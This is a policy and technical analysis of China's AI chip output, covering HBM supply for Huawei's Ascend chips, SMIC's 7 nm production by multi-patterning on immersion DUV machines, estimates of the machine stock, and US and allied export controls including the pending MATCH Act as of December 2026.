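| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | Two distributors' unusual revenue |

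The 950PR avoids the HBM shortage. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. A purported photo of the chip supports this, because the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, so Huawei sells it for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters least.

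For the 910C, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including the memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then assumes that smuggled HBM went into some of the 2025 chips, leaving enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Huawei can't use the leftover stacks in the 950DT, which needs newer and larger ones.

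The 280,000 figure is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the leftover memory would be enough for only 150,000 chips. If it got 90%, there would be enough for 410,000.

The smuggling estimate is even less certain, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It takes CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue above their normal level, assumes all of it came from restricted HBM, and divides by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, enough HBM for 80,000 chips would sell for about $180 million. If the smugglers charged $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough HBM for only 40,000 chips.

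Smuggled memory is too small a share of the total for this to matter much. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the larger risk, given the reports about CXMT. The 950DT was also due only in the fourth quarter, so Huawei would have had to build 320,000 of them in a few months. Without any 950DTs, the total is 1.18 million.

The 750,000 950PRs are the largest item and the hardest to check, because the figure is for planned rather than actual shipments. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This supports Epoch AI's total less than it seems to, because half of that total comes from another report of Huawei's plans.

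The 910Cs make up 29% of the chips but nearly 40% of the computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei would have to replace the 910Cs in 2027 with chips that use Chinese or smuggled memory.

### Memory or wafers

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis think memory limits Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000, if it had HBM for every logic die. They also point out that China asked the US to relax its HBM controls in trade talks, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography tools.

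Huawei's own designs are better evidence of an HBM shortage. Its highest-volume chip has half the memory bandwidth of the previous one, a sacrifice that a company with enough HBM would be unlikely to make.

Liang and Li, writing in DigiTimes, instead emphasize SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity. But they compare it with China's ability to design chips, not with its memory supply, so memory could be an even tighter limit. The two shortages may also affect different companies. Huawei has priority for SMIC's wafers, so it can run out of memory first, while a startup that can't get wafers is held back before memory becomes a problem.

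Whether wafers or memory limits Huawei depends largely on how many advanced wafers China makes. Epoch AI's mix of chips would take roughly 4,500 wafers a month from SMIC if leftover TSMC dies supplied all the 910Cs, and about 11,000 if SMIC had to make those dies too. With the earlier rough estimates for Huawei's phones and Cambricon, the total is 17,000 to 24,000. If China makes under 20,000 wafers a month, as Nikkei's sources say, wafers are about as scarce as memory. If SMIC alone has capacity for 60,000, it has plenty to spare, and memory is clearly the limit.

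The 950PR makes wafers more important, because each one works without HBM but still needs two logic dies. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. If Huawei sells 750,000 950PRs, the HBM shortage will have lowered the quality of its chips more than their number.

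A stockpile of unused SMIC dies at Huawei would show that memory is the scarcer part, while a stockpile of unused HBM would show that wafers are. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes these figures, but the growth in CXMT's HBM production will provide a test. If Ascend production rises in step with it while SMIC adds little capacity, memory was the limit. If Ascend production doesn't rise, the problem is probably wafers or packaging.

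## Making 7 nm chips with older lithography machines

SMIC makes 7 nm chips with immersion DUV machines, which can't print the finest lines of such a chip in one exposure. It forms those lines in several stages, which is more expensive, takes longer and yields fewer working dies. China has bought more than 300 of these machines. In theory, they could process several times as many advanced wafers as China makes, so the number of lithography machines probably doesn't limit its output today.

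### What one exposure can print

The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure follows the Rayleigh formula:

CD = k₁λ/NA

CD, the "critical dimension", is the width of the line. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the photoresist and the angle of the lighting. Chipmakers try to lower k₁, but it can't go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines.

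The numerical aperture can't exceed 1 in air. Immersion machines fill the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which lets light through at steeper angles and raises the aperture to 1.35. Because lines need gaps between them, engineers usually quote the pitch, which is the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The pitch is twice the CD when lines and gaps are equally wide.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | Narrowest line at k₁ = 0.25 | Smallest pitch |
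|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 104 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 71 nm |
| EUV, most machines | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 20 nm |
| EUV, newest machines | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 12 nm |

The EUV apertures come from *Walkthrough — Design an EUV Lithography Stepper*, an anonymous engineering guide. Real machines don't quite reach these limits. ASML's NXT:1980i, the immersion model China has bought most, can print 38 nm lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. That corresponds to a k₁ of 0.27 and a pitch of 76 nm, so better optics or resist could improve resolution only slightly.

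The tightest metal wiring has a pitch of 64 nm in TSMC's 16 nm process, 40 nm in its 7 nm process and 28 nm in its 5 nm process, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, from early 2023. These pitches are too small for immersion machines to print in one exposure, so the machines have needed more than one for the finest layers since the 16 nm generation. An EUV machine can print a 28 nm pitch in one exposure at a k₁ of 0.34.

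### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest way to get finer lines is to split the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the lines in between. If the second exposure is 3 nm off, each of its lines is 3 nm too close to one neighbour and 3 nm too far from the other.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this by placing all the lines with one exposure. To make lines at a 40 nm pitch:

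1. A lithography machine prints lines at an 80 nm pitch. An etching machine transfers them to a temporary film and narrows them to about 20 nm.
2. A deposition machine covers the tops, the sides and the gaps with an even film 20 nm thick.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down. It clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides of the lines.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, now at a 40 nm pitch.
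5. A final etch copies the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

For quadruple patterning, the fab uses the walls as new starting lines and repeats steps 2 to 4, which gives four lines for each original one. The spacing depends mostly on film thickness, which fabs can control to a fraction of a nanometre. But errors build up over the two rounds and can make the gaps alternately wide and narrow.

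The result is a set of long parallel lines joined at the ends. A circuit needs separate pieces of wire, so the fab has to cut the lines with further exposures. The lines take only one exposure, and alignment is mainly a problem for the cuts. SemiAnalysis instead describes quadruple patterning as four layers of lithography that need aligning.

Cuts are subject to the same resolution limit as lines. Two cuts in the same exposure have to be at least roughly 76 nm apart, but a circuit often needs them on neighbouring lines. That takes about two exposures at a 40 nm pitch and about three at 28 nm.

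Each cut also has to sever one line without damaging the next. If the cut's edges are aimed at the middle of the gaps between lines, the cut can be off by up to 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch and 7 nm at a 28 nm pitch. Tom's Hardware gives the NXT:1980i an alignment error of 2.5 nm between machines of the same type. That takes up a quarter of the first margin and more than a third of the second, and variation in the cut's size or the lines' position takes up more. A fab can reduce the error by using the same machine for all of a wafer's critical layers, but the wafer may have to wait for that machine while others stand idle.

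### What the extra steps cost

In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as much immersion-machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They want the US and its allies to restrict sales and servicing of immersion machines.

Four immersion exposures require about the same investment in lithography machines as one EUV exposure, assuming an immersion machine costs $70 million and an EUV machine $200 million. An immersion machine processes at least 275 wafers an hour and an EUV machine about 220. Most of the extra cost of using immersion machines therefore probably comes from the etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement that go with each exposure, and from the dies that fail.

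Each added step can introduce defects that ruin a die. Suppose that 20 extra steps each add 0.005 fatal defects per square centimetre, an invented figure. Together they add 0.1 per cm², or an average of 0.4 for a 400 mm² die. By the simple yield formula, e^(−0.4) is 0.67, so a third of the dies that would have worked now fail. For a 665 mm² die, almost half fail. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that considers immersion sales a loophole in the export controls, also says multi-patterning lowers yields dramatically and makes production slower and more expensive.

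A chipmaker with state support can afford the higher lithography costs at 7 nm. SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling the cost of lithography on a 14 nm-class process would raise the total wafer cost by only about 19%. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV.

The optics of immersion machines also allow 5 nm chips. An immersion machine can print lines at a 112 nm pitch with a comfortable k₁ of 0.39, and quadruple patterning then reduces the pitch to 28 nm. The difficulty is making all the later steps work on the same die. Fedasiuk and Torres say SMIC's 5 nm process is 40–50% more expensive than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. Their figures come from a March 2025 news article about projected costs, so they are not measurements. If a wafer costs 45% more and 20% of its dies work, compared with an assumed 60% at TSMC, each working die would cost more than four times as much.

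AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that SMIC has apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm, though that depends partly on whether N+3 counts as a 5 nm process.

Going beyond 5 nm is much harder, although quadruple patterning could in theory reach a pitch of 19 nm. At a 20 nm pitch, cuts on neighbouring lines would take about four exposures, and a 2.5 nm alignment error would use up half of the 5 nm margin. The holes that connect layers of wiring are even harder to make, because they crowd together in two directions and the number of exposures can grow with the square of the density. Layers that needed one exposure at 7 nm also start to need two or more. Each extra exposure must be aligned with less room for error and is another chance to ruin the die. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) also argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography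 and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that multi-patterning becomes less competitive at 5 nm and below.

### How many immersion machines China has

The most detailed count comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that wants to ban all exports of immersion machines to China. In *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage* (September 2026), Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 ASML immersion machines between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 are NXT:1980i models, 28 are newer and about 45 are older, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*.

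CTS counted imported machines, some of which may no longer be running. It did not subtract those that fabs had retired or re-exported, and it left out foreign-owned fabs in China. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous lithography engineer who opposes the proposed ban, puts the number in operation at 350, which may be the CTS figure rounded up.

CTS and AEI both estimate that about 90 immersion machines went to China in 2024. AEI's Fedasiuk and Torres calculated this as 70% of the 129 that ASML sold worldwide. For 2025, CTS estimates 89 of the 131 sold. Tom's Hardware considers the total of 343 plausible but notes that ASML's published accounts aren't detailed enough to reconstruct the yearly numbers. CTS also estimates that Chinese fabs spent more than $13 billion over the two years, or about $73 million a machine, which is within the usual price range of $60–80 million.

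The AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 "DUV machines" from 2021 to 2024. That figure must cover only immersion machines, because ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone, and China accounted for 41% of its system sales that year. If 90 of the 180 arrived in 2024, that was triple the average of about 30 a year from 2021 to 2023. Subtracting the 180 and the 89 imported in 2025 from the CTS total leaves 74 for early 2026 and the years before 2021, which is reasonable.

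China has about 1,400 ASML systems of all kinds, but most can't print the critical layers of a 7 nm chip economically. SemiAnalysis calculated that even dry DUV machines could reach a 40 nm pitch with quadruple patterning, but at a higher cost than immersion machines. China has begun to build its own immersion machines, but Tom's Hardware reports plans for only about five in 2026.

### From machines to wafers

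Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that each immersion machine can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, which is 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year. Ninety machines could then make 216 million exposures a year, enough, they say, for "several million" 7 nm-class wafers.

They don't show how many exposures they allow per wafer. They say that a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and that about a dozen critical layers need two to four immersion exposures each, which would be 24 to 48 in total. Some other layers need one immersion exposure, but many use cheaper machines, so 80 is a cautious figure for the number of immersion exposures. The figure comes from a 2016 trade article, written before anyone was mass-producing 7 nm chips.

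Lithography machines don't run at full speed all year, because they stop for maintenance, wait for wafers, and spend time on test wafers and mask changes. The last column below assumes that a machine produces 60% of its maximum output. This is a guess, since fabs don't publish the figure.

| Immersion exposures per wafer | Basis | Wafers a month from 90 machines, running nonstop | Wafers a month at 60% |
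|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 critical layers, two exposures each | 750,000 | 450,000 |
| 48 | 12 critical layers, four exposures each | 380,000 | 230,000 |
| 80 | Every lithography step uses immersion | 230,000 | 140,000 |

Even the lowest result, 140,000 wafers a month, is more than double the 60,000 SemiAnalysis forecasts for SMIC in 2026, and seven times the 20,000 that Nikkei's sources gave as the upper limit for all of China. It also includes only the machines China bought in one year.

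If each machine runs at 60% of the ceiling and each wafer needs 48 to 80 exposures, making 20,000 wafers a month takes 8 to 13 machines, making 60,000 takes 24 to 40, and reaching China's goal of 100,000 takes 40 to 66. Huawei's reported target of up to 1.6 million AI dies in 2026 would need only four to six machines, even if SMIC got just 14 good dies from each wafer. China has enough immersion machines for any of these output levels, so we can't use the number of machines to determine which estimate of its current output is right.

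SemiAnalysis made a similar estimate in early 2023, writing that SMIC already had over a hundred DUV machines and could use them to make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. But it later modeled SMIC's capacity at only 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, after nearly three more years of imports.

Much of the difference comes from the machines' other uses. In testimony to Congress, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) pointed out that the same machines make 28 nm chips, 7 nm chips and high-bandwidth memory. Memory factories use many of them. If each of CXMT's roughly 350,000 wafers a month needs 15 immersion exposures, which is also a guess, CXMT alone would need about 44 machines. YMTC, which makes flash memory, also needs some, as do the many fabs that make 28 nm chips for cars and appliances.

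Those uses probably don't account for all 343 machines. The Foundation for American Innovation says some of the machines China buys for older chips go into storage and others move to advanced production lines. SMIC may also have some machines it can't use yet, because it was still missing supporting equipment in early 2026.

Multi-patterning makes the shortage of supporting tools worse. Quadruple patterning adds two rounds of deposition and several etches to every layer that uses it, and each cut needs its own etch and alignment check. A fab that replaces EUV with immersion lithography needs more etching, deposition and measurement machines to process the same number of wafers. US rules also restrict the advanced versions of these tools.

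### How much AI computing power the machines could support

CTS modelled what would happen if lithography were the only limit on China's AI chip output. Brown explains the model in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview. It assumes that:

- China learns to make its own etching and deposition tools, so they no longer hold back production.
- Chinese companies move every immersion machine to their most advanced fabs and make only AI chips with them, and none for phones.
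- China can't build enough good immersion machines of its own to expand production much until some time in the 2030s.

On these assumptions, the machines China already has could support AI chip production at only about a tenth of the US level through 2035. "US production" here must mean American-designed chips, wherever they are made. Brown thinks China could approach or even reach parity in ten years if it keeps importing about 90 machines a year, US growth slows, and China makes a determined effort to prioritize AI.

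The assumption about moving machines is extreme, but Chinese companies wouldn't always have to move them. According to Lianhe Zaobao, CTS says a company can upgrade an existing production line, or send half-finished wafers from one fab to another for particular steps. The machines also have to keep working for a decade, and Fedasiuk and Torres say the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML.

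Lianhe Zaobao reports that CTS thinks one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalents a year in a properly equipped Chinese fab. The cautious version of the AEI calculation gives about the same figure. At 80 exposures per wafer and 60% running time, one machine handles about 18,000 wafers a year. With 14 good dies per wafer, two dies per chip and an 80% packaging yield, those wafers make about 101,000 910Cs. At 48 exposures per wafer, the total is about 169,000.

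The one-tenth result is harder to reconcile with these figures. China has about 300 machines of the NXT:1980i type or newer. At 100,000 chips a year each, they could support 30 million 910Cs a year, or about 24 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia will make about the same amount of computing power in 2026, so by this estimate China's existing machines could match Nvidia if China had everything else it needed, including the memory.

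Both results can be right if "a tenth" describes later years, when American-designed output has reached about 240 million H100-equivalents a year, ten times Nvidia's 2026 level. If output doubled every year, it would get there in a little over three years. The ratio would also be lower if CTS reserves many of the machines for making HBM and the 100,000 figure covers only logic dies. But for 2026 or 2027, a tenth looks too low as a limit set by lithography alone. China's actual output is far below either figure, at 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity according to Fedasiuk and Torres.

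The parity scenario depends on more than imports. Importing 90 machines a year for ten years would add 900 to the existing 343, making the stock about 3.6 times as large. If the current machines can support a tenth of US output, the larger stock could support a little over a third. Closing the rest of the gap would require slower US growth or more computing power from each Chinese wafer, for instance through better yields.

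Imports may already be falling below the rate in that scenario. China's share of ASML's system sales dropped from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, then to 19% and 14% in the first two quarters of 2026. ASML said the 2024 figure was high partly because it was delivering a backlog of earlier orders. The shares cover all machine types, so they don't show exactly how many immersion machines China is still buying. If purchases fell to 30 a year, the 2021–2023 level, China would have about 640 machines after ten years instead of 1,240, before any retirements.

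## What the tool restrictions forbid, and what still gets through

As of December 2026, nobody can legally sell China an EUV machine. But ASML can still sell many Chinese fabs an immersion machine good enough for 7 nm chips, and its engineers can maintain the machines in fabs that make such chips. These gaps exist mostly because many bans depend on who the buyer is or what its factory makes, and because Dutch and Japanese rules are looser than American ones. The MATCH Act, a bill close to passing in Congress, would close many of these gaps.

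### What the rules attach to

A restriction can attach to different features of a sale:

- The tool's performance. A countrywide control covers every buyer in China, so officials don't have to know where a machine will end up.
- The buyer. The main American device is the Entity List, a trade blacklist run by BIS. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company anything that falls under US jurisdiction.
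- The factory's purpose. American suppliers need a licence to equip any Chinese fab that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or memory above certain thresholds, even if its owner isn't on the Entity List. CXMT is the main company in that position.
- American people, parts or technology. US citizens and residents can't support China's advanced fabs without a licence, even if they work for a foreign company. US rules can also reach a foreign machine through its American components, or because American technology went into making it.
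- Servicing. A licence requirement can cover repairs, spare parts and software updates for machines that a fab already owns.

The Entity List restricts sales to specific companies. Suppose Lam Research has an American-made etching machine that works equally well for 28 nm and 7 nm chips, which toolmakers call "node-agnostic", and that isn't covered by countrywide controls. Lam needs no license to ship it to an unlisted Chinese company that makes 28 nm chips, but it has to apply to BIS for one to sell the same machine to SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

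BIS often approved such applications. According to an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, two of the five largest toolmakers, which the report doesn't name, filed 262 applications between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149, denied 27, returned 45 without a decision and had yet to decide the rest. Under the 2020 listing, officials were to presume denial only for tools "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below, and to judge everything else case by case. The approved tools were therefore probably for older processes, though a machine that works across process generations could also help SMIC make advanced chips.

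The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to machines made abroad. A South Korean toolmaker needs a US licence to sell an etching machine to one of the listed Chinese chipmakers that the rule targets, even if the machine never enters the United States. This is because the machine contains chips, and nearly all chips are made with American equipment or software. Tokyo Electron doesn't need a licence to ship a comparable machine from Japan, because the rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Without that exemption, the US could already stop most of the sales that this section describes.

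### How the controls built up

The first important restriction came from the Netherlands. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It has not allowed an EUV sale to China since.

| Date | Measure | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands refuses to license EUV exports to China | Tool |
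| December 2020 | The US puts SMIC on the Entity List | Buyer |
| October 2022 | The US restricts certain advanced tools for all of China, supplies to any fab making advanced chips, and Americans' work for those fabs | Tool, purpose, people, servicing |
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of tools | Tool |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines | Tool |
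| October 2023 | The US extends its reach to the older NXT:1980i when it is going to an advanced fab | Purpose, American parts |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Tool, with decisions depending on the buyer |
| December 2024 | The US adds 24 types of tools and about 140 companies and other organisations, and applies the foreign direct product rule to toolmaking | Tool, buyer, American technology |
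| September 2025 | The US extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates; it suspends this in November | Buyer |

American tool controls had not changed in substance since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (June 2026). BIS's November 2026 rule concerns foundries and AI chips, so the December 2024 controls are still the basis of current tool restrictions.

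The 2025 affiliates rule substantially widened the restrictions. It put any company at least half owned by a listed company under the same restrictions as its owner, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. The US suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a truce between President Trump and Xi Jinping, in which China paused new controls on rare earths. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so affiliates are covered again unless the US extended it.

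Even when in force, the rule has a large gap, because it covers companies that a listed company owns but not its sister companies. The Select Committee describes a Shenzhen state investment company that owns four companies: two fabs linked to Huawei, a third company in the same network, and the toolmaker SiCarrier. If only one of the four were listed, the other three could keep buying. The US has listed all four, but it had to identify each of them to do so.

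The table below shows how these rules apply to particular sales. The examples are simplified, and any licence decision could differ from the outcome shown.

| Sale or service | Can it go ahead in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| EUV machine to any Chinese fab | No |
| NXT:2000i or newer immersion machine to any Chinese-owned fab | No |
| NXT:1980i to SMIC's 7 nm fab | Very unlikely to get a licence |
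| NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips | Yes, with a Dutch licence |
| American node-agnostic etching machine to SMIC | Only with a US licence |
| The same machine to an unlisted maker of 28 nm chips | Yes |
| Japanese node-agnostic etching machine to SMIC | Usually |
| American engineers servicing tools in an advanced Chinese fab | Only with a US licence |
| Dutch or Japanese engineers doing the same work | Usually |

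### The NXT:1980i

The countrywide limit on immersion machines depends on how accurately a machine aligns one layer with the next. The American threshold is an alignment error of 1.5 nm when the same machine prints both layers. According to ASML's specifications, the error is 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and 1.6 nm for the NXT:1980i, so the countrywide ban covers the NXT:2000i, while the NXT:1980i remains available to most Chinese buyers. Both machines print lines of the same width, and a chipmaker can use either for 7 nm production.

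Chinese chipmakers responded by nearly tripling their orders for the NXT:1980i between 2023 and 2024, according to the Select Committee, while their orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. Officially, the buyers were fabs that make older chips, but foreign governments have few ways to check where a machine ends up.

The Dutch licence requirement of September 2024 could have closed this gap, because the government must now approve each NXT:1980i export. But the government has kept approving sales to fabs that don't make advanced chips. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that China imported 89 immersion machines in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, which suggests that the requirement made little difference to the total.

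Dry DUV machines are mostly unrestricted.

### What the toolmakers sold

The Select Committee obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. The committee wants much broader bans, but its figures come from the companies themselves, so they are some of the best evidence available. The figures don't show that any company broke the law, and the committee says it didn't investigate whether any did.

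Chinese customers paid the five companies $38 billion in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue. That was 66% more than in 2022, when the share was about 25%. These figures imply that the toolmakers' revenue from the rest of the world fell by about $9 billion over those two years. Growth in sales to China more than offset that fall, which helps to explain why the companies were reluctant to lose Chinese customers. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the Chinese total in 2024.

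China's share was even higher for ASML's older machines. It bought 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Its share of the dry machines sold rose from 36% to 64%. Across all of ASML's lithography machines, China bought 59% of the units in 2024 but accounted for only 36% of the company's revenue, because EUV machines are much more expensive and go to other countries.

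The difference between American and foreign toolmakers shows what the looser Dutch and Japanese rules allow. The committee counts a company as "restricted" if it is on any of three US government lists. In 2024, sales to companies that were already restricted at the time came to:

- $786 million for the three American toolmakers together, down 56% since 2022
- $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron
- $2.98 billion for ASML

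ASML sold these companies nearly four times as much as the three American toolmakers combined, partly because no US company makes a competing lithography machine. Tokyo Electron is a better comparison because it sells the same kinds of tools as Lam and Applied Materials. It also sold more to restricted companies than the three American firms combined, so some of the business they lost under US rules probably went to Japan.

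"Restricted" is a broad label, however, because only one of the three lists, the Entity List, controls exports. The second bars Americans from certain investments, and the third identifies companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. A sale to a company on the second or third list might have needed no licence.

Lam's sales show the weakness of listing companies one at a time. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while sales to companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Most of the new business therefore went to customers that the US restricted soon afterwards, many of them in December 2024. The machines reached China whether these newer companies were stepping in for the listed ones, as the committee suggests, or Lam was simply selling to whoever was building fabs.

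ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies fell somewhat in early 2025 from their 2024 level. The data cover only a few months, which is too short a period to tell whether the two toolmakers had changed their policy.

### Two figures for ASML's China sales in 2025

China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales, meaning new machines, in 2025. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) gives a lower figure of 29.1%, which is China's share of total net sales, including servicing and upgrades.

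China accounted for 33% of ASML's machine sales in 2025 but 29.1% of its total net sales, because the total includes servicing and upgrades, where China's share was only about 17%. ASML reported total net sales of about €32.7 billion, of which €24.5 billion came from machines. China's shares therefore amount to €9.5 billion of total sales and €8.1 billion of machine sales, which leaves about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades in China. This is close to the $1–1.5 billion a year that IO+ says people usually cite for ASML's service revenue there. In 2024, China's share of total sales (36%) was also lower than its share of machine sales (41%).

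ASML expects China to provide about 20% of total net sales in 2026, which should be compared with the 29.1%, not the 33%. The fall in China's share overstates the fall in its purchases if ASML's sales elsewhere are growing. For example, if total sales rose by 20% in 2026, a drop from 29.1% to 20% would reduce China's share by about 31%, but sales to China would fall by only about 18%.

### What the MATCH Act would change

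Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and the Senate in April 2026. It would ban "chokepoint" tools, above all immersion lithography machines, from going anywhere in China. It would also restrict both sales and servicing of nearly all equipment for particular Chinese companies and fabs. The US would first ask its allies to adopt the same controls. If they didn't, the US would impose them directly on Dutch and Japanese companies.

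The immersion ban would matter most for the NXT:1980i. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* gives the NXT:2000i class as an example of what the bill covers, but the Netherlands already keeps those machines out of China. A June version of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines chokepoint tools partly by their export control categories but omits one of the parameters for lithography machines. The omitted parameter appears to be alignment accuracy. If so, the ban covers every immersion machine that can print lines of 45 nm or less, including the NXT:1980i.

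An earlier version also banned cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures, for all of China, but lawmakers removed that ban. Under the June text, officials would review the list every year and add any tool or component that China can't make in large numbers at comparable quality. Added components could include light sources, lasers and optics, which Chinese toolmakers need for their own machines.

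The House and Senate versions differed in several ways:

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Companies covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, with their affiliates | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC; any Chinese-owned fab making advanced chips; Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing at those companies | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it | Licence required |

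The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), a sponsor of the bill, lists the five companies in the Senate version. The House text identifies its three by referring to a 2022 law that names them. The House version leaves out Huawei and Hua Hong, but Hua Hong's new 7 nm line and any advanced fab that Huawei runs would still be covered because of what they make. The company-specific rules wouldn't apply to Hua Hong's older fabs, but the countrywide ban on immersion machines would.

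Both versions exempt foreign-owned fabs, with some conditions. The House text exempts only existing fabs that remain foreign-owned and foreign-operated. The exemption protects the plants that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run in China.

Most news reports give the allies' deadline as 150 days, which is the Senate bill's figure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), put before the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, set it at 240 days, and the June text kept that figure. Both chambers' versions allow an extension only under certain conditions. The House text requires officials to certify that an ally is taking concrete steps towards matching the controls.

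If the bill becomes law at the end of December, the allies' deadline would fall between late May and late October 2027, depending on the version and whether the US grants an extension. Chinese chipmakers would have a strong reason to buy as many machines as possible before then. At the 2025 rate, they would import about 37 immersion machines in 150 days and about 73 in 300 days. The House version would require officials to explain how they are preventing stockpiling before they can extend the deadline.

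If an ally refused to apply the controls, the US could enforce them by removing that country's exemption from the foreign direct product rule. It could also claim jurisdiction over any machine with American parts, however few, or restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with the American components they buy. ASML depends on American components, so it would struggle to ignore a US order.

ChinaTalk says the bill would carve the controls "into stone", because a president could no longer relax them alone. This overstates the permanence of the House version, which would expire after five years, though it would still outlast Trump's current term.

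### Where the bill stands

Congress hasn't passed the MATCH Act yet, but it is likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports it. In July, sources told reporters that it would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill that month for unrelated reasons, so lawmakers went on to settle the combined text in private.

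On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final defence package. His was the last approval needed from the congressional leaders involved, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They expected Congress to release the package within days. Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

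The people said that the bill had changed little except in its treatment of servicing. Toolmakers will need US permission to maintain restricted machines, but the law won't ban the work, which is close to the House wording. Much of the effect will depend on the officials who decide on the licences, since an administration that wanted good relations with Beijing could approve most of them. It is unclear from the reports which of the two deadlines survived.

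Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that "our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," according to a Reuters report cited by Zhang. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in making this argument because the restrictions put up to $9 billion of its sales in China at risk, according to IO+.

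ASML could also face conflicting laws in China and the United States. Under decrees from 2026, Beijing can severely punish a foreign company that drops a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. ASML could be punished in China if it stopped servicing a Chinese customer's machines because of the MATCH Act, and in the United States if it continued without a licence.

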